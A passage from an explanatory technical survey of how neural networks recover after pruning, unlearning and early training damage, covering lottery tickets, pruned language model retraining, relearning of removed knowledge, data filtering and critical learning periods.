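5. Repeat from step 2 until the network is as small as required.

The rounds leave 80%, 64%, 51.2% and so on of the weights, or 16.8% after eight rounds.

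In a small classifier of handwritten digits, winning tickets kept the original accuracy until 2.9% of the weights remained. With the same masks but new random initial values, accuracy began to fall when 21.1% remained, so the mask alone is not enough. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by tracing which features very small networks learn, and describes a ticket as a mask and its initial values.

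### Stable subnetworks regain full accuracy

Rewinding to the random starting weights fails for larger networks. Frankle and colleagues tested subnetworks near the highest sparsity at which any rewinding point gave full accuracy. They also trained copies of each subnetwork with different SGD noise to see whether the copies ended in the same region.

| Network | Accuracy lost when rewound to step 0 | Subnetwork stable from |
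|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.1 points | the start |
| VGG-16 | 2.8 points | step 1,000 |
| ResNet-20 | 3.2 points | step 500 |
| Inception-v3 | 2.4 points | epoch 6 |
| ResNet-50 | 2.4 points | epoch 5 |

A ResNet-20 pruned to 16.8% of its weights reached about 88.5% accuracy when researchers reset the remaining weights to their values at step 0 and trained it again. A random mask gave 88.6%, and the original mask with new random starting values gave 88.8%, so neither the mask nor the starting values had helped. Resetting the weights to their values from around the step where the subnetwork became stable let it match the full network's 91.7%. The other three unstable networks showed the same pattern.

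Pruned subnetworks often became stable earlier than the full networks. For ResNet-50 this happened at epoch 5 instead of epoch 18.

Changing the learning rate also made subnetworks stable. At a tenth of the usual rate, a ResNet-20 subnetwork was stable from step 0 and matched the accuracy of the full network. But the full network reached only 88.8% at that rate, so the subnetwork had a lower accuracy to match.

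Stability alone does not guarantee full accuracy. Randomly pruned LeNets were close to stable, with only a slight rise in error between copies, but still fell 1.6 points short of it. The experiments also do not show that stability causes the recovery, since rewinding to a later step both makes the subnetwork more stable and gives it better starting weights.

For ResNet-20, Frankle and colleagues found three ranges of sparsity:

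| Weights remaining | Which subnetworks can reach full accuracy |
|---|---|
| More than 80% | even randomly pruned ones |
| 80% to 13.4% | only those from iterative magnitude pruning |
| Less than 13.4% | none, at any rewinding point tested |

VGG-16 has far more weights to spare. Its corresponding limits were 16.8% and 1.2%.

### How pruning and retraining move through weight space

Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, explained these results geometrically. If a network has three weights, its possible states fill a three-dimensional space. Pruning one weight fixes it at zero, which confines retraining to a plane in that space. The pruned network can regain its accuracy only if the plane passes through a region of low error.

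The researchers measured the error barrier between the solutions from consecutive rounds of pruning. At higher sparsities, there was no barrier if both solutions had full accuracy. A barrier appeared at about the sparsity where retraining stopped restoring full accuracy.

In the early rounds of pruning, the network stayed in its low-error region even before it was retrained. In later rounds, pruning moved it out of the region and retraining brought it back to the same one. Eventually the mask confined the network to a plane that apparently did not cross the region, and retraining ended outside it with a higher error.

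To find out why retraining returns to the same region, Paul and colleagues moved the rewound weights in a random direction, by the same distance that pruning would have moved them, and then trained the networks. At every rewinding point where pruning had worked, the randomly perturbed networks also ended in the region of the previous solution. Training from these points therefore tolerates large perturbations in general, including the one that pruning causes.

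A network can return to the previous region in every round and still end up outside the first one. On ImageNet, the researchers found a barrier between the first and last fully accurate solutions, even though each was connected to the next. There can also be a barrier between the unpruned network and the first pruned one, because the unpruned network is often still unstable at the rewinding point. A heavily pruned network may therefore have moved far from the original, even if it recovered successfully in every round.

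The same geometry helps to explain why one large cut does more harm than several small ones. Suppose the low-error region extends a distance rᵢ from its centre in direction i, and pruning moves the network a distance R. If D is the number of weights before pruning, the number that must survive is about

d\* = D − Σ rᵢ²/(R² + rᵢ²)

The formula assumes that the region is a simple bowl and that the mask is random. Suppose a network has 100 weights, and its region is wide in 50 directions (r = 10) and narrow in the other 50 (r = 0.1). If pruning moves the network a distance of R = 1, about 50 weights must remain. If R = 10, about 75 must remain. Removing more weights at once increases R, so more weights must remain even though fewer are left.

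The formula predicted the limits of random pruning well. Magnitude pruning could sometimes remove slightly more weights because the smallest weights tended to lie in directions where the region was wide. But the region narrowed as the network lost weights, so later rounds had to remove a smaller share.

Paul and colleagues also suggest why fine-tuning does worse over many rounds. Both kinds of rewinding produce new small weights, which the next round can remove without moving the network far. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate produces fewer of them, so the next round of pruning perturbs the network more.

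### Predictions after rewinding

A rewound network can also recover in function, at least compared with another pruned network. In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) gradually removed 80% of a ResNet-50's weights during training. They then rewound the remaining weights to their values at step 2,000 and trained five copies with different random seeds.

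| Networks with 80% of weights removed | Accuracy | Predictions that differ from the pruned network |
|---|---|---|
| Rewound to step 2,000 | 75.7% | 9.4% |
| Same mask, new random values | 71.2% | 20.3% |
| Pruned from other starting weights | 75.7% | 16.2% |

The pruned network had an accuracy of 75.6%. A barrier separated it from the copies that started from new random values, but not from the rewound copies.

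The rewound copies disagreed with each other on 8.9% of images and with the pruned network on 9.4%, so they had returned to its function about as closely as variation between random seeds allowed. Evci and colleagues concluded that lottery tickets succeed by relearning the solution that produced their mask. Pruning may already have changed the original network's function, and the experiment does not show by how much.

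### Allowing removed weights to grow back

Some methods change which connections a sparse network uses during training. At regular intervals, RigL removes the smallest active weights and activates the same number of missing ones. It chooses the missing weights with the largest gradients, which can be computed even though those weights are fixed at zero. An older method, SET, chooses the new weights at random.

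Evci and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with 80% of their weights missing from the start. With a fixed random mask, accuracy was 70.6%. SET raised it to 72.9% and RigL to 74.4%, compared with 76.8% for the full network. They report that a network trained with RigL can match a full network if it trains five times as long.

Training can therefore partly correct a poor choice of missing weights if it can change which weights are missing. But these networks began sparse and stayed equally sparse, so the experiment doesn't test whether a trained network would regrow the same weights it had lost.

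### Rare classes and difficult images

Average accuracy can hide losses that fall on a few classes. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ResNet-50s on ImageNet at each of several sparsities. They pruned gradually during training so that the remaining weights could adjust. For each class, they tested whether accuracy had changed by a different proportion than average accuracy had. They also counted the images for which the most common prediction among the 30 pruned networks differed from that among the unpruned ones.

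| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes affected unevenly (of 1,000) | Images with a different answer (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

Some of these differences would occur without pruning. The test for uneven effects gives a false positive 5% of the time, so it would flag about 50 classes by chance. Storing the weights as 16-bit numbers, which left average accuracy almost unchanged, gave 58 affected classes and 2,019 changed images. The results for 30% sparsity are therefore close to ordinary variation, but those for 70% and 90% are well beyond it.

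The changed images were harder than average. Unpruned networks classified only 40% of a sample of them correctly. People who examined the images judged that 44% required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of other images. They also found that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, so not every changed answer is a real loss.

Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, tested four pruning methods on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. The most common X-ray category had 44,625 training images and the rarest had 88. With all four methods, rare classes generally lost accuracy at lower sparsities than common classes did.

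Two of the methods included training after pruning, so training did not remove the pattern. However, both methods pruned networks that had learned only from everyday photographs, then trained them on the medical images. The results therefore show that sparse networks have more trouble learning rare diseases, but not that they fail to relearn them. A likely reason for the trouble is that a class with 88 images contributes very little to the average loss, so little of the remaining capacity is used for it.

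### Language models after light and heavy pruning

Lightly pruned language models can recover most of the accuracy they lose with little training. *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation* (2025) reports results for LLaMA-7B after structured pruning removed 20% of its 7 billion weights. Pruning lowered the model's average accuracy on commonsense questions from 60.0% to 57.5%, and a brief recovery stage raised it to 59.8%.

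More heavily pruned models need more training data to recover. In *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, lightly pruned models retrained on 5% of the data reached over 90% of the performance they reached with the full dataset. Models that had lost more than half their weights needed the full dataset. According to the paper, light pruning leaves the model's knowledge mostly intact but in need of realignment, while a heavily pruned model has to relearn much of it.

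*CAST* (2025) estimates how much training full recovery would take. For a fixed network, the usual relationship between the loss and the number of training tokens D has the form

L(D) = E + B/D^β

where E, B and β are constants fitted to shorter runs. Setting L(D) equal to the original model's loss and solving for D gives the required number of tokens. This number grew roughly in proportion to how many tokens per weight the original had trained on, so models with longer pretraining needed longer recovery. These figures are extrapolations. If E is higher than the original loss, the formula has no solution, and no amount of training would be enough.

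### Pruning compared with a fresh start

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, tested how much a pruned model benefits from the original model's training. They pretrained an 8-billion-weight model on 200 billion tokens, removed about half of its weights and retrained it on another 50 billion tokens. They compared the result with two models of the same shape that started from random weights, one trained on only those 50 billion tokens and the other on all 250 billion. The table gives the average accuracy on eight tests.

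| Pruning method | What it removes | Random start, 50 billion tokens | Pruned, then 50 billion | Random start, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron-depth | whole layers | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Minitron-width | parts of every layer | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| FLAP | parts of every layer | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Wanda | individual weights | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |

The pruned model always did better than a model trained from random weights for the same amount of training, so the remaining weights still held useful knowledge. When the large model already exists, retraining the pruned model on 50 billion tokens gave roughly the same accuracy as training from random weights on 250 billion.

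Xu and colleagues concluded that only fine-grained pruning keeps an advantage over the longer run from scratch, but in their results FLAP, which removes whole groups of weights, also stayed ahead.

The advantage over a random start shrank as retraining continued and as more weights were pruned. It nearly vanished when about 81% of the weights were gone. In the version that removed layers, this left only two of the original 32. A model pruned this heavily can still improve with training, but barely faster than one that starts from random weights.

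### Distillation and the abilities that remain damaged

Many developers now retrain pruned models by distillation, in which the smaller model learns to reproduce the original's probabilities for every possible next token. The training loss is the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities, so distillation directly optimizes for recovery in function. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) says this approach, known as Minitron, needs less than 3% of the original pretraining data. *UniComp* (2026) reports that one 4-billion-weight model took 94 billion tokens of distillation, after another 100 billion to adapt the original model to the new data. *Ministral 3* (2026) repeatedly applies pruning and distillation to produce a series of progressively smaller models from one large model.

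Some of the difference between a pruned model and the original remains after distillation. *ReCal* (2026) measures this difference token by token. The worst-affected fifth of tokens accounted for over 80% of the total damage from pruning. On those tokens, the average KL divergence from the original model fell from 2.11 to 0.71 after ordinary fine-tuning, and to 0.63, about 30% of its initial value, after distillation on text written by the pruned model.

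Pruned models are particularly slow to regain arithmetic and programming abilities. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models and fine-tuned them on answers written by the unpruned versions. A pruned Llama model regained about 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks where it had to write out an answer.

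Training specifically for school mathematics problems did not close the gap:

| Model | Before pruning | After pruning | Best score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |

With a single layer removed from its middle, Llama often got the first token of its answer wrong on arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, so the greater chance of a mistake in longer answers cannot be the only reason the models failed.

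More retraining may not be enough either. A publicly released Minitron model, which was pruned to half its layers and then retrained on about 94 billion tokens, scored 23.9% on the mathematics problems after further fine-tuning, about half the score of its unpruned counterpart. Shrestha and colleagues treat this result as suggestive because the model differed from theirs in several other ways, and they do not claim that full recovery is impossible.

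The pruned model may have too few layers to do arithmetic well. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so a model with fewer layers can carry out fewer successive operations before it has to produce a token. If depth is the limit, a model of the same depth trained from scratch on plenty of data should have similar trouble with arithmetic. If it does not, the pruned model's difficulty comes from the weights it inherited.

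## Abilities removed from a network and learned again

Some researchers deliberately remove one ability from a network, whereas pruning is usually meant to keep them all. They then retrain the network to see how quickly the ability returns. Relearning is often much faster than the original learning, and it can restore things the retraining doesn't include.

### Recovery of items left out of retraining

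Hinton and Sejnowski described this effect in 1986. Hinton and Plaut analysed it in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987), where they trained a network with 100 hidden neurons to pair 100 random inputs with 100 random outputs, each a string of ten zeros and ones. After 1,300 passes through the data, the network had learned every pair. They then trained it on five new pairs, which damaged its performance on the old ones, and retrained it on only half of the old pairs. At first, the half they left out improved almost as much as the half they retrained. This was still true when they retrained only ten of the 100 pairs.

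The pairs were random, so learning one could not reveal a rule that helped with another. Retraining on some pairs also helps the rest because many of the same weights store all the pairs, and retraining pushes those weights back towards their old values.

A network with two weights shows how this works. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it has learned the correct outputs for input A, (1, 0), and input B, (1, 1). If damage adds 0.3 to the first weight and 0.1 to the second, the output for A is wrong by 0.3 and the output for B by 0.4. Retraining on A alone changes only the first weight. When that weight returns to its old value, the error on B falls to 0.1.

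Retraining on A doesn't always help B. If the damage adds 0.3 to the first weight and subtracts 0.5 from the second, correcting the first weight increases the error on B from 0.2 to 0.5. But if the damage is equally likely to point in any direction, retraining on A at first helps B in three cases out of four.

The effect grows when many items help one another. For inputs made of random zeros and ones, Hinton and Plaut calculated that a small amount of retraining on one pair improves another by about a quarter as much as retraining that other pair directly. If m pairs are retrained, an omitted pair therefore gains m × 0.25, while a retrained pair gains 1 from its own training and 0.25 from each of the other m − 1. The ratio of the two gains is

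0.25m / (1 + 0.25(m − 1))

This is 0.94 for 50 retrained pairs and 0.77 for ten. The formula applies to networks without hidden neurons and only to the start of retraining. The benefit to the omitted pairs shrinks as the errors on the retrained pairs disappear.

A network can also improve on items omitted from retraining by generalizing. For example, a network retrained on some additions may get better at others because it has learned how to add. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* separates this generalization, which doesn't depend on what the network learned originally, from recovery, which does. In networks with hidden neurons, recovery occurred even without generalization, and it was greater when the weights moved further back towards their old values.

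### Savings

Savings measure how much less training it takes to relearn something than to learn it the first time:

savings = 1 − (steps to relearn / steps to learn originally)

If a network needed 1,000 steps to learn a task and 50 to relearn it, the savings are 1 − 50/1,000, or 95%.

High savings don't show that the network kept the ability. During some of the original 1,000 steps, the network may have learned general skills that it still has, such as recognizing edges in images or the grammar of a language. A better comparison is with a control network that had the same training except for the task itself. If the control learns the task in 60 steps and the original network relearns it in 50, the savings relative to the control are 1 − 50/60, or 17%, and general skills explain most of the original 95%.

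### Location names in pruned language models

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied where a removed concept reappears. They first fine-tuned DistilBERT (66 million weights), DistilGPT2 (82 million) and a 12-layer GPT-2 for three epochs each to find the names of people, places and organizations in news text.

To find the neurons most closely associated with places, they measured each neuron's average activity on words labelled as locations and on other words. They ranked the neurons by the difference, set the weights of the top half to zero and retrained the model. The table shows the F1 score for all types of name. F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of the names it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

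| Stage | DistilBERT, location neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, location neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability, then regained most of it in two epochs. Lo and colleagues describe this as rapid, but the original fine-tuning took only three epochs, and they don't report how soon the model reached 0.915 during that fine-tuning. Relearning could therefore have been only slightly faster than the original learning.

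In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did more damage than removing the location neurons, which is odd if the location neurons were the most important for the task. A likely reason is that random pruning removed more of the earliest layer, and damage to a transformer's first layers is usually the most harmful. The earliest layer contained only 1% of the neurons in the top half of the ranking, so pruning by rank left it almost intact, while random pruning would have removed about half of it.

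Before pruning, the largest share of the neurons that responded strongly to locations was in the last layer of DistilBERT and DistilGPT2, and in the next-to-last layer of GPT-2. After retraining, such neurons were spread over the middle and later layers. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share fell from 22% to 9%, while the share two layers earlier rose from 14% to 20%. In GPT-2, they were distributed fairly evenly. The share in the last layers may have fallen partly because pruning had removed so many neurons there.

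The neurons that took over the concept had often responded to something similar before. One DistilBERT neuron at first responded most strongly to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its strongest responses included "Palestinian" and "Damascus". After eight, they included "Maltese" and "Malaysian" as well as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" again, so the neuron had added the new concept to its old one. Lo and colleagues caution that the link between a neuron's old and new concepts is only a tendency.

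### Self-repair without training

A network can also compensate for damage immediately, with no change to its weights. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues switched off one attention layer of a language model while it processed a text, and later layers changed their output, which made up for part of the loss. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found the same effect in several families of models when they switched off single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. The repair was incomplete and varied from one text to another. Part of it came from normalization, which rescales what remains after a head's contribution disappears. Self-repair happens within a single forward pass and ends when the missing part is switched back on, whereas relearning lasts because it changes the weights. Self-repair can also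 make a pruned component look less important than it was, because the score measured straight after pruning already includes the compensation.

### Three explanations of fast relearning

Fast relearning has at least three possible explanations:

- **Disconnection.** The weights still contain the ability, but something blocks it from affecting the output. Retraining only has to remove the block.
- **Reuse.** The ability is gone, but related features remain, such as a neuron that responds to nationalities. Retraining builds the ability again from these parts.
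- **Fresh learning.** The retraining data teach the ability, as they would teach it to any capable network.

More than one of these explanations can be true. Lo and colleagues' results fit all three, because they retrained the models on examples of the same task and did not compare them with a control model that had never learned it.

Researchers can test for disconnection using facts that nobody could guess, such as birthdays. If retraining a network on some people's birthdays also improves its answers about other people's, the weights must have contained those extra answers, because the retraining data can't have supplied them. This test doesn't work for skills, because practice on some multiplications helps with others, so researchers need the control network instead. If the control network learns just as fast, reuse and fresh learning are enough to explain the result.

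Disconnection can be very simple. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes toy networks trained to stop reporting one feature of their input while still reporting the others. In one group of these networks, restoring only the biases (constants added to each neuron's input) was enough to make the network detect the feature again. To count as recovered, a network had to report the feature when it was present and not when it was absent, so a larger output alone was not enough.

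### Held-out facts after unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular training data without training a new network. *Position* (2026) argues that the term should be used strictly, to mean producing a network equivalent to one trained on everything except those data. Under this definition, if the removed data also contributed to a useful skill, the unlearned network has to lose that skill too. The paper classifies methods that aim to preserve the skill as suppression or editing.

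Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave a precise condition for deletion. Suppose a question asks whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has deleted the answer, the final weights should not depend on which year was correct. In symbols,

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the correct answer, θ and U(θ) are the weights before and after unlearning, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

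Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with held-out facts. They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, then retrained it on 628 of the removed facts and tested it on 157 others. They chose the facts so that knowing some would not help anyone guess the rest. Their measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

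Both accuracies are for the held-out facts after the same retraining, so comparing them separates recovered knowledge from any benefit of practice with the question format.

For facts from pretraining, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods, counting only versions in which the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material. Most of the supposedly removed information was therefore still in the weights.

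The result was different for facts that the model had learned only through fine-tuning. The researchers taught the model random birth years for invented people, then tried to remove this information. One method again left most of it recoverable, but the recovery rate for the other two was below 35%. Even that may overstate how much remained, because guessing among four answers is right 25% of the time. If the original model scored 90%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 28%.

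Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse. Tests that teach a model invented facts and then remove them may therefore overstate how well unlearning removes knowledge from pretraining.

They also ran two checks on the method. In the first, a model that had never learned the invented birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones after the same retraining, so the birthdays used for retraining revealed little about the others. In the second, they made sure the information stayed in the model by teaching it the birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then training only the second half to hide some of them. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

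A low score on this test still doesn't prove that the facts were deleted. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others.

### Other signs of suppression

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, examined 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers and found that most changed only the final decision. The intermediate layers still contained the features that distinguish the removed classes, and the researchers could use these features to restore much of the lost performance.

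Removed knowledge can also return when nobody is trying to restore it. *CATA* (2026) describes a classifier that unlearned several image classes one after another. Its accuracy on the earlier classes had partly recovered by the end, although the later steps were meant to remove other classes. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a language model on harmless text that excludes the removed content can bring some of that content back. If the later training contains none of the removed material, the networks can't have learned it again from that training. The most natural explanation is that unlearning disconnected the knowledge without erasing it.

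### Networks with the same outputs and different savings

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether an unlearned network would still relearn quickly if its outputs were already perfect. They trained a 100-million-weight language model on English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on English only. The second model shows what ideal unlearning of Korean should produce.

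They then trained two students to copy the outputs of the English-only model on both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. By the end, both students gave nearly the same outputs as the English-only model, with a KL divergence close to zero.

When the researchers trained all three models on Korean, the student that had once been bilingual learned it much faster. The student that started from random weights learned at about the same speed as the English-only model. The same thing happened with arithmetic, when the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division and keep addition and subtraction.

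The English-only model and the student from random weights are the controls that Lo and colleagues' experiment lacked. All three models started with nearly the same behaviour and trained on the same Korean text, so fresh learning doesn't explain the difference between them. The bilingual student's weights must have kept either hidden knowledge of Korean or features that made Korean easier to learn. Recovery in function is therefore limited evidence, because two networks can match on every output that researchers compare and still respond very differently to further training.

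### Copying behaviour into a fresh network

Distillation may make the removal of an ability last. Lee and colleagues first suppressed an ability with an ordinary unlearning method, then trained a network with random initial weights to copy the suppressed model's behaviour. The new network did not inherit the traces of the ability that remained in the suppressed model's weights. It relearned the ability much more slowly than the suppressed model did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without the relevant data.

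A complete restart is expensive, so they also tried partial damage. Their method, UNDO, mixes the suppressed model's weights with random noise before distillation:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

θ is the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the noise level and α sets how much of each weight the noise replaces. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 with a noise value of 0.30 becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.30, or about 0.22.

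More damage made relearning slower, but the network also needed more training to regain its other abilities. Resistance to relearning Korean grew roughly in proportion to α, while resistance to relearning arithmetic improved meaningfully only when α was at least 0.55. Most of the effect came from shrinking the old weights, and the amount of noise mattered less. How much the network retained therefore depended on how much of its old weights survived, even though training repaired its visible behaviour each time.

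At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the computation. The result was weaker for Gemma-2-2B, a publicly available model with about 2 billion weights. Its average score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. The researchers think they trained the model too little after the damage, because they used only 0.015% as much text as in its original pretraining.

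### Networks that never learned the ability

Filtering the pretraining data avoids the problem of hidden knowledge, because the network never learns the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text without documents about a hazardous area of biology. The models' other abilities did not noticeably suffer, and they substantially resisted learning the subject later, even through 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of related text. This was more than ten times the resistance of models that had learned the subject and then had it suppressed. Training on unrelated text soon undid the suppression but left the filtered models unchanged, as one would expect if they had nothing hidden to recover.

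The filtered models could still use information about the subject if it appeared in their prompt. Filtering had removed the facts from their weights but not their general ability to read and reason about them.

A later experiment found much less resistance. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as the test subject and trained models on text from which they had removed the most strongly medical documents. They counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text. They also tested a method that combines filtering with suppression by following every 50th pretraining step with one step that raises the loss on medical text.

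| Weights in the model | Filtering only | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

The largest filtered model caught up after about 100,000 tokens, although its pretraining had used about 20 billion. Savings calculated from these two numbers would exceed 99.99%, even though the model had seen little medical text. Very fast learning alone therefore does not show that a network once had an ability and retained it in hidden form.

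The two filtering results may differ because O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions about specific facts, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well models predicted medical text. A model can learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers from a small sample, and this alone lowers the loss, but rare facts take longer. The models also differed in size and subject.

The last column shows the opposite of savings. The largest model with suppression needed about 20 times as much medical text as the model that had simply been trained without it. Suppression had apparently left the weights in a state that made medicine harder to learn, so the speed of relearning doesn't prove whether knowledge was deleted or survived. Some of this difficulty disappeared with more training. By the end of a longer run, the suppressed models resisted medical questions no better than models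 trained with a finer filter that removes individual medical words.

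## Damage early in training that later training does not repair

In most of the cases so far, the perturbation changed the weights directly, and further training reversed most of the increase in loss. But a network that first trains on poor or incomplete examples can end up less accurate than one that had good examples from the start, even after a full course of training on the good ones. This effect is stronger than the early sensitivity to tiny perturbations, which changes the region where training ends but not the accuracy.

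### Blurred images in the first epochs

In animals, a critical period is a time in early life when a temporary loss of sensory input can do lasting harm. A kitten that can't see through one eye during this period may never gain normal vision in that eye. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017), Achille, Rovere and Soatto looked for the same effect in a convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 images.

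Each network trained for its first N epochs on blurred images, made by shrinking every image from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging it again, which destroyed the fine detail. It then trained for another 160 epochs on clear images, the same number as a network that had never seen a blurred image.

Networks recovered if the researchers switched them to clear images early enough. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, final accuracy was much lower, and in the worst cases the network made three times as many errors as one trained without blur. To find the most sensitive period, the researchers blurred the images for only 40 epochs and varied when the blur began. Sensitivity peaked around epoch 30, when accuracy would normally be rising fast. Blur that began much later had little or no effect.

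Other temporary changes did less harm:

| Change to the early training data | Lasting effect |
|---|---|
| Blurred images | up to three times the errors |
| Random noise in place of images | some harm, but less than blur |
| Upside-down images | almost none |
| Labels swapped between classes | almost none |

An upside-down cat still has edges and fur, so most of what the network learns from it remains useful, and later training can correct swapped labels in the last layer. Noise did less harm than blur, which is more surprising because noise contains no information about the images. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network trained on blurred images wrongly learns that images have no fine detail, whereas a network trained on noise learns nothing about images.

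The effect also appeared in a ResNet-18, in a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, and with Adam instead of SGD. It was larger in deeper networks.

The falling learning rate could explain why later training didn't repair the damage. In the main experiment the rate fell by 3% per epoch, so a network that switched to clear images at epoch 60 started on them at 0.97⁶⁰, or about 16%, of the initial rate. A network that switched at epoch 100 started on them at 5%. The critical period remained when Achille and colleagues kept the rate constant, so the falling rate can't be the only cause. But that constant rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the initial rate in the main experiment, so the control doesn't show whether clear images at a high rate would have repaired the damage. They also say that no amount of further training helps, but 160 epochs can't establish that.

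### Fisher information

Achille and colleagues explain critical periods using Fisher information, which measures how strongly a network's outputs depend on the exact values of its weights. If someone changes the weights by a small amount δ, the KL divergence between the old and new outputs is about ½δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information. F is a table with a row and a column for every weight. This is too large to compute, so the researchers used the sum of its diagonal entries:

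tr(F) = average of ‖∇ log p(y|x)‖²

Here p(y|x) is the probability the network assigns to label y for image x, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The average is over the training images, with labels drawn from the network's own predictions.

During normal training, the Fisher information rose sharply at first, then fell once accuracy began to level off. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell with it. The researchers conclude that a network forms its strong connections in the first phase and then loses the ability to move them.

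Measurements of single layers support this. A network trained on clear images relied mostly on its middle layers, but one that saw blurred images for 100 epochs relied on its upper layers, and this hardly changed after the images became clear. When the blur ended sooner, the network partly shifted back to its middle layers. Upside-down images did not disturb the normal reliance on the middle layers.

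The match between sensitivity and total Fisher information is weaker evidence, because the total also depends on how confident the network is. Suppose a classifier has a single weight w and gives "cat" a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). Its Fisher information is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Some of the later fall in Fisher information may therefore come from growing confidence rather than a loss of flexibility.

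### Competition between inputs

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports that critical periods also occur in deep linear networks, which are simpler because they have several layers but no ReLU or similar function between them. The paper attributes these periods to the depth of the network, the structure of the data and competition between sources of information.

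A small example shows how such competition could work. A network adds up two paths, one from each of two inputs that carry the same signal. The strength of a path is the product of its two weights, and the strengths should add up to 1. If all four weights start at 0.1, both paths start with a strength of 0.01 and grow together to 0.5. If the second input is missing at first, the first path grows to 1 alone. The error is then zero, so gradient descent does not strengthen the second path when its input returns. Even if some error remained, the second path would grow slowly, because the gradient for each of its weights is multiplied by the other weight, which is still 0.1.

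*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) calls this "winner-take-all" and distinguishes it from a general decline in the ability to learn. *Lost but not erased* (2026) makes a similar point about speech models. Early exposure to a language left traces in the models even when no measurable skill in that language remained. The models' capacity to learn did not change with age, so the order of experience was enough to produce the effect.

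### Warm starts

Training on too little data early on can do harm even if the data have no other flaw. A warm start begins training from the weights of an earlier run instead of new random values. This seems sensible when new data keep arriving, because the earlier network should be close to a good solution for the slightly larger dataset.

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, tested this by training networks on a random half of a dataset until they converged, and then on all of it. They compared these networks with others trained on all the data from new random weights. The table shows accuracy on new images after training with Adam.

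| Network and dataset | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN (house numbers) | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Three-layer network, SVHN | 76.7% | 69.4% |
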